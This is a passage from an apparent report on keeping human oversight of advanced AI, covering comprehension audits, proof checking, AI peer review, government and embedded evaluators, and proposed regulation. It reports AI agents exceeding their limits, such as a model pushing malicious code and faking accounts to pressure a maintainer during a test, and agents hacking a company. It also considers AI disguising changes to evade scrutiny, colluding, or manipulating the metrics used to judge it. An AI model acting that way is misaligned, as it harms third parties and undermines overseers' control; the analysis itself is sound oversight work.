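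Auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed warning signs, such as a drop in review comments. A failed audit would halt the release of everything that depended on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release work and would have to withdraw earlier releases. The company could not discipline individuals for failing an audit.

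The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If a share f of contributions would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one that fails. If a tenth would fail, 22 audits give a 90% chance. But if only one in a hundred would fail, a 90% chance takes 230 audits, or more than two years at the two a week that Bodkin and colleagues suggest for a trial. Random audits can therefore show that a company is losing control in general, but they will probably miss a single team that has lost control of something dangerous.

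Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two outside auditors full time for three months, or about 1,000 hours in total, and take 150 hours of the company's time. This excludes training the auditors and giving them access. If audits became binding, the larger burden would be slower development, because staff would have to understand work that they might otherwise have approved unread. Competitors that skipped the audits would gain an advantage, one reason Bodkin and colleagues want regulators to require audits eventually. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give some outside evaluators deep access, but have not agreed to let them test what staff understand.

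No leading AI company has tried comprehension audits. A trial that found no gaps in understanding would be hard to interpret, because either the staff understood their work or the auditors asked the wrong questions. A team can also understand a change well and still miss a subtle fault, so audits could not replace testing.

### The PHP emergency

Faults that reviewers miss can stay in a program until somebody looks for them with better tools. In October 2026, security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October.

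Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

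AI can speed up finding flaws and writing fixes, but somebody still has to check that an emergency fix doesn't break anything, and every website's operator has to install it. Restricting access gave operators time for this and, unlike the theft of a customer database, was easy to undo. The response seems to have worked, but one emergency is not enough evidence that maintainers would keep up if AI found such flaws every week.

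### How a proof checker replaces the reader

Mathematicians have gone furthest in removing the human reader from routine checking. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks formal proofs one step at a time. For instance, if it has accepted "A" and "if A, then B", it will accept "B". A longer proof takes more computing time, but the program that people have to trust stays the same size. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a theorem, which would expose a proof that had assumed its conclusion.

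People still have to check that the formal statement says what was meant, and Lean's conventions can mislead them. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and Lean also defines 1/0 as 0. These cause no trouble for people who know them, but a careless translator could end up proving something much easier than the intended theorem. The Riemann hypothesis has a vetted formal statement, but hundreds of less famous problems may not.

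This became a practical problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers about 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. A referee who spends weeks on a difficult paper costs far more.

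*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the results as ranging from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. It also observes that mathematicians are shifting their trust from referees to Lean. For papers without a Lean proof, however, the referee is still the main safeguard. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Bryna Kra, who complained even before the October release that machines were producing solutions faster than mathematicians could read them.

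A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it may fill a gap or take a different route. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, but a mathematician who reads the written proof to learn why the result is true may be reading an argument that no program has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can produce faithful translations in every case. Good translations of most papers may still be possible, but somebody would have to compare the two versions.

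### What the Fields medallists object to

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians value them as a route to understanding. Solving such a problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers will break this link. They also say that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

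According to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had long been publicly optimistic about AI and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. It followed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union had endorsed in June.

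Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that even people who only want answers need understanding, because without it they often ask the wrong question. He adds that AI is much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that a solution nobody can follow is barely progress. His example, which involves no AI, is the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture. It has had little impact because other mathematicians have been unable to understand it fully. This matters for oversight because Lean can verify that a theorem is true, but mathematicians need to understand the subject to judge which theorems are worth proving next.

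Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages by many people, more than any individual can fully absorb. He thinks groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way. His employer has an interest in the answer, but the precedent is fair. However, humans wrote the classification over decades, and the people who wrote it could explain their parts to one another, which nobody can yet do for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

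### Peer review without a proof checker

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, so journals and conferences still rely on referees' opinions, and AI now writes many of their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI writing, examined about 19,500 papers and 75,800 reviews submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. It estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of the reviews but only about 1% of the papers, as *Nature* reported in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). Such detection software makes mistakes.

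The papers had about four reviews each. If AI-written reviews were distributed at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one (1 − 0.79⁴) and about 20% at least two. An editor who sees two similar reviews might take them for independent opinions when both came from the same model. The second review then adds little, because its errors are correlated with those of the first.

AI can help referees without replacing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews that people had already written. It pointed out vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore the comments, and 27% of those who received them revised their reviews. The revised reviews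 were on average 80 words longer, and researchers who compared the versions blind found the revised ones more informative.

Asking for the person's judgement first should also reduce the deference to AI advice seen in experiments. But the trial measured the quality of the reviews, and a clear, detailed review can still miss the error that makes a paper worthless. Testing whether reviews catch such errors would require papers with known errors, like the planted bugs in software.

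### Which kinds of checking can grow

Lean's kernel can keep up with almost any volume of proofs, but few institutions can put their work into a form that a program can check completely. A software firm can automate its tests, but a program can pass every test and still do something nobody wanted. When work can't be checked completely, random sampling is the next best option, because the sample does not have to grow with the output. If experts closely examine 400 randomly chosen changes and find faults in 5%, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%, whether the firm made ten thousand changes that year or ten million.

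Sampling measures how often mistakes happen but leaves most of them uncorrected. That is acceptable when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a badly worded help page, but much less so when they could leak medical records or corrupt the training of an AI model. An institution with too few reviewers would therefore do better to have them check every irreversible change and a sample of the rest than to spread their attention evenly. This works only if somebody can tell in advance which changes are irreversible, and an AI system trying to avoid scrutiny might make its changes look routine.

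Somebody must also be responsible for acting on what the checks find. Many open-source projects now allow AI help if contributors disclose it, take part themselves and take responsibility for the result. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that projects with such policies see more disclosure and longer exchanges between contributors and reviewers, though these projects may have been more careful to begin with. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. But accountability doesn't give reviewers more time. At He and colleagues' company, each reviewer was handling twice as many pull requests as before, so a rule that held reviewers responsible for every approval would also have had to limit how many they could give.

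## Case reports: governments and outside evaluators

Reviewers inside a company answer to its managers, who may want to release a product whatever the reviews find. Governments and outside evaluators can add a check that managers do not control. To do so, they need access to the AI systems, competence to judge them, speed, authority to act, and independence from the companies they judge. A restaurant inspector likewise has to get into the kitchen, recognise spoiled meat, arrive before many people have eaten it and be able to close the restaurant, and should not depend on the owner for a salary. If any one of the five is missing, the others can be nearly worthless. For AI, each becomes harder to secure as models improve, because stronger models require more expert testers and faster releases require faster tests.

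Most of the evidence on whether anyone meets these requirements comes from case reports, nearly all less than a year old. They can't prove that oversight prevented any harm, because nobody knows what a company would have done without it. An evaluator who finds no problems may have examined a safe system or missed something unsafe. Companies that let evaluators in voluntarily may also be more careful than companies that would do so only if forced.

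### A test that took five months to build

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a good case for judging competence and speed. Its testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

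AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
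|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The result does not show that the public version of either model could do the same to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended.

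Still, once a model beats a range every time, the range can't show how much better the next model is, except by how quickly or cheaply it wins. AISI has to design its tests for models that do not exist yet, and models keep improving faster than it expects. It tracks their time horizon on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability instead of METR's 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the revised rate, the horizon would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Newer models have exceeded that projection too.

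AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model within days and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, a rating it uses for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI published its results on 1 December, so the public learned of the independent test about two weeks after the model became available. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences. This advice was for potential victims and did not limit the model.

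Testers also have to contain the models they test. During an exercise in July 2026 that compared seven models over 122 runs, AISI discovered that agents had taken unauthorised actions. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left internet access on. To its credit, the institute published an account of the incident, which it says caused no harm. But if the best-staffed government tester can lose control of an exercise, less experienced ones probably will too.

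### METR inside Anthropic

Testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model that staff use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, therefore argues that evaluators need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It does such work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

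In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

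The best evidence that access helps comes from a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR could read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, an argument that would have been hard to make from the public report alone.

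METR also produced its own estimate, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, so the extra access did not remove much of the uncertainty.

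Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, a much broader right than the terms it announced in October allow. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text.

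In November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not provide the full report or the missing information, because disclosure could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026) accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race between companies worse. But Anthropic could have let the committee read the evidence in private, and it did not offer to do so.

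In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) had predicted some of these problems, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

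METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the text. This is reasonable evidence that METR judges independently. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Unlike bank examiners, who can rely on a regulator with legal powers, METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent and on the embarrassment the company would face if it withdrew that consent.

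### OpenAI's assessors and the three dismissals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar "employee level" access in September. Two months later, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Here is how two of the agreements compare with METR's at Anthropic:

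| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What they can examine | Roughly what the company's own risk staff can | Whether models try to undermine oversight, within agreed limits on access | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | Redactions and requests for delay |

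NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, though in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) he also calls the four assessors credible and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. But the assessors examine different things, so if one misses a problem, the others may not be looking for it.

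One of the terms addresses the secrecy. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its staff may publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. Readers who know that an evaluator could not see a certain kind of evidence can at least discount the findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

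Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

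Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may have good reasons to restrict sensitive information even when the person sharing it means well. Outsiders lack the evidence to decide. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If employees become more cautious with evaluators, the evaluators could get a desk and a laptop but little of the informal knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include terms on discussions with employees, so the coming reports may show whether staff talk freely.

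### The power to stop a model

AISI and METR can publish a warning, but neither has the legal power to make a company withdraw a model. Three proposals before the US Congress would give a government agency that power. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of 4 December, none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how the regulator would use its power:

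| Proposal | Distinctive measures |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

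The difference between blocking and approving matters most when the regulator is slow. A company may release a model before the regulator has understood it, unless the release needs approval. But a long queue of useful models would put pressure on officials to approve them quickly, just as overloaded code reviewers tend to approve changes without comment. Approval before release would do little about accidents inside a company, such as those Apollo Research worries about, unless it also covered internal use. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act are better suited to that problem.

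Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of cyber task that models complete reliably kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time (2^(18/4.7)). At AISI's older estimate of 8 months, it would still grow almost fivefold. Neither projection is reliable over so long a period, but models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating a hardened one between April and December 2026, which is less than half that time. A new regulator does need time to hire people who understand the technology, because without them it could not judge the models it had authority over. The obvious compromise is to give an existing body a few emergency powers while the new one recruits.

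Courts already have authority, but they usually use it after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face incident. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, and misled people about its safety. The court has not yet decided whether these allegations are true.

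Blycha and colleagues propose enforcing the law at the moment an AI agent acts. A register would tie every agent to a person or company with legal responsibility for it. Software would check each act against contracts and legislation, and could cancel the authority of any agent that broke the rules. This would help most with clear limits, such as a cap on what an agent may spend. A standard such as "reasonable care" would be much harder to check in a fraction of a second. The proposal does not address agents whose operators never register them. Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice among the open questions.

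### Private verifiers with a government licence

Governments may struggle to hire enough experts to oversee AI, because AI companies pay far more. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments license private firms to do this work. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Each AI developer would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would choose its own methods of achieving those results. Verifiers would compete on price and quality, and the government would supervise them and withdraw the licences of those that did badly. Verifiers could offer higher salaries than a ministry and adopt new tests, including comprehension audits, without waiting for new legislation.

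The danger is that developers will choose whichever verifier is most lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, companies that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A verifier gains from leniency whenever

extra fees > probability of losing the licence × value of the licence.

If the licence is worth $50 million and leniency would bring in another $5 million, the government has to catch lenient verifiers more than 10% of the time. It cannot wait for disasters to expose them, because even a careless developer might go years without one. It would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests, which takes the kind of expertise AISI has, though less of it than testing every model itself would.

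Changing who chooses and pays the verifier can reduce the problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is much simpler than judging an AI model. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate the strongest models, so random assignment would do less to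 keep evaluators independent of AI companies.

### Regulators that use AI

Agencies can also try to keep up by using AI themselves. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms. It is preparing to take over the money laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses from roughly two dozen professional bodies. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) predicts that the FCA will need software that reads filings and directs investigators to the worst offenders first. In June, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets, which produces a billion rows of data a day.

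These plans have not yet produced a measured effect. Reviewing filings faster would not by itself show that the FCA was catching more money laundering. The FCA could check whether the software helps by sending investigators to some firms picked at random as well as to those the software ranked highest. If they found as much wrongdoing in the random group, the ranking would be useless. Random visits would also reveal kinds of fraud that the software has not learned to look for, which matters because criminals can use AI to make their filings look ordinary.

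Financial firms' own use of AI makes supervision harder. In *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, Nassr and Mueller (2026) note that supervisors have little data on which firms use AI and how. Many supervisors also struggle to say what keeping a "human in the loop" should mean in practice. Even a regulator with excellent AI tools would lack access to firms' AI systems if it did not know where they were.

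US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting their expert staff. Caputo (2026) connects the two trends in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. AI may let fewer people handle more cases, but if an agency loses the staff who could have recognised the AI's mistakes, it
becomes less competent even as it works faster.

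### Whether overseers have to keep up intellectually

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, thinks some of these problems have no institutional solution if the capability gap becomes large enough. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), he argues that theories of government tacitly assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability. Citizens can demand reasons from an official because they could understand them, and they can contest a decision because they can tell when it harms them. Rost examines what would happen if a superintelligence had limited legal authority, for instance to verify compliance with treaties, and assumes that it would honestly try to do its job.

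Rost's central example is the accountability of central banks. The banks publish minutes, their leaders answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace those leaders when their terms end. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still ask hard questions, so a weakness in one check need not weaken the rest. But every check requires somebody outside the bank who can judge its work. If nobody could, the checks would all fail together, because legislators would not understand the minutes, would not know which answers were evasive and would have no sound basis for replacing anyone.

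This is the problem of correlated errors again. Suppose three separate checks each miss a serious abuse 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But suppose 10% of abuses are too complex for any overseer to recognise. Each check can still miss 20% overall, but about 10% of abuses now get past all three, more than twelve times as many as before. A fourth check would hardly help, because it would miss the same complex abuses.

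An obvious objection is that Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions. He judges the AI by theories that require people to understand their rulers, then assumes an AI that people cannot understand. He replies that his tests give varied results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them to fail everything. That is true, but it doesn't show that real AI systems will be incomprehensible in the way he assumes. He distinguishes between systems that people cannot understand because they lack the tools or access and systems whose reasoning no human mind could follow. His example of the first kind is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developer kept the method secret, but in 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use it in sentencing, provided that they received warnings about its limits. Anthropic's redactions are a similar problem,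 and a law could require disclosure to a regulator, but no law could enable people to follow reasoning that is beyond any human mind.

Central banks also suggest a reply to Rost. Few legislators could run monetary policy, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is near its target. They judge the bank by its results, so they need much less expertise than the bankers. Rost accepts that this works while the gap is modest. He doubts it would work with a superintelligence, because it could influence the statistics people used to judge it, and people might be unable to tell which results it had caused. Having a separate body collect the statistics reduces the risk of manipulation. Working out which results the overseen institution caused is already hard with central banks, and economists still argue about how much credit they deserve for low inflation.

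Courts manage a gap in expertise differently, by reviewing procedure. Judges who review a decision on air pollution ask whether the agency kept a record, considered the evidence and gave reasons, without repeating the chemistry. US Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that such procedures have preserved legality but often check the paperwork instead of the substance, and have slowed government. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments. Courts therefore show that people can hold experts to rules without matching their knowledge, but not that people can tell when the experts are wrong.

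Caputo thinks AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise. Judges and members of the public could ask an AI system which assumptions a decision depended on, or use it to search a record that nobody has time to read. He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI. First, they would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Second, an update that in effect changed a rule would require the same procedure as changing the rule openly. If a new version of a program for assessing disability claims began to reject people the old one would have accepted, the agency might have to consult the public first. Third, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards, rather than to agencies' expertise in general.

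One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions. But an audit of average accuracy can miss rare, serious errors, and judges who read an AI's summary may defer to it as readily as people deferred to AI advice in experiments. Caputo believes current systems could support the dossiers and audits, after testing in each field. He considers it more speculative that AI could let courts check whether a decision was actually right. That would depend on progress in scalable oversight and in understanding how models work.

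Rost does suggest possible solutions, which are to have several AI systems check one another and to give them authority only where people can judge the results. Controlling inflation might meet that second condition, since the figures arrive every month and officials can reverse a change in interest rates, but a pension reform meant to last fifty years would not.

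## Cooperation between people, states and AI agents: models and trials

A regulator's authority usually stops at its country's border, so a company or army elsewhere can do what the regulator forbids. Rost suggests having AI systems check one another, but they might collude. Oversight therefore depends on who cooperates with whom. Rival governments would have to keep agreements that each could gain by breaking, and AI agents would have to work together without turning against the people they serve. Cooperative AI is research on AI systems that help people, organisations, states and other AI systems achieve and keep joint gains.

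### What cooperation requires

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) organises this research programme around four requirements: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. One of its examples is preparing for a pandemic, which takes all four. Governments have to understand one another well enough to agree on who should pay. They have to communicate about things they might prefer to hide, such as a new outbreak. They also have to make believable commitments, such as not holding back shared medical supplies in a crisis. Institutions, from informal norms to courts and voting systems, make all of this easier.

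AI can already translate between negotiators, and it may help them work out what the other side wants. Commitment is harder, because two parties can understand each other perfectly and still have good reason to cheat. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states agree not to deploy a weapon. In each round, both get 3 points if both comply and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point instead of 3.

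If one state could bind itself to comply if and only if the other did, the other would get 3 points for complying and 1 for cheating, so it would comply. States can rarely bind themselves so firmly, but if the game repeats, each can threaten to abandon the agreement once it catches the other cheating.

### How quickly cheating must come to light

Whether that threat works depends on how long a cheat goes unnoticed. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a point in the next round. If d = 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. A state that always complies gets 3 points a round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 points in each of the k rounds before the other notices, and 1 point in every round after that, worth

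(5 − 4dᵏ) / (1 − d).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or

dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

At d = 0.9, complying is worth 30 points. Cheating is worth 28.7 if the other side takes six rounds to notice and 30.9 if it takes seven. The agreement can therefore survive a delay of six rounds but not seven.

AI could help by shortening the delay. If analysts take ten rounds to find a hidden weapons site in satellite images, the agreement fails, but if AI cuts this to five, it holds. AI could also help the cheat hide the site for another three rounds, and the agreement would fail again. Or it could let the cheat build more weapons before anyone notices. If cheating then yields 6 points a round instead of 5, dᵏ has to be at least 0.6 and the longest tolerable delay falls to four rounds, so an agreement with five-round detection would fail.

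Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. At d = 0.9, a state that cheats for one round gains 2 points immediately but loses 18 points in later rounds if the other side finds out. An 11% chance of discovery each round is therefore enough. False alarms also shorten agreements. If an AI detector wrongly accused a state in 5% of rounds and every accusation ended the agreement, the agreement would last 20 rounds on average. Real governments can investigate an accusation or punish a small violation mildly, so these numbers illustrate the mechanisms but don't predict how long any treaty would last.

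### An AI mediator in Britain

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment on whether an AI mediator could help parties find terms they can accept. They named the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants wrote down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafted many statements for the group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the system then predicted how each participant would rank the drafts and used those predictions to simulate an election. Participants could criticise the winning draft, and the AI could revise it.

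The experiment involved 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the AI's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. The revised statements also incorporated objections from the minority. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest lead over the 50% that would mean no difference.

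Preferring a statement was much easier than accepting a treaty would be, because the participants did not have to give up territory or weapons. They also had little reason to misstate their views, whereas a negotiator who knew how the mediator worked could exaggerate demands to tilt the draft in their favour.

Critics have mostly questioned the mediator's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's (2025) argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion to aim at consensus. For example, a statement about immigration that nearly everyone can sign may leave out what they disagree about. Palomo Hernández adds that designers build in a particular view of what deliberation is for when they choose what to optimise and how to combine opinions.

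*Habermolt* (2026) points out that the mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If each of 10,000 people needs an hour, the discussion takes 10,000 hours of human time however fast the AI drafts. *Habermolt* explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives. That would save most of those hours but bring back the problem of oversight, because people would have to check that their representatives argued for what they wanted.

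### AI agents that share a lake

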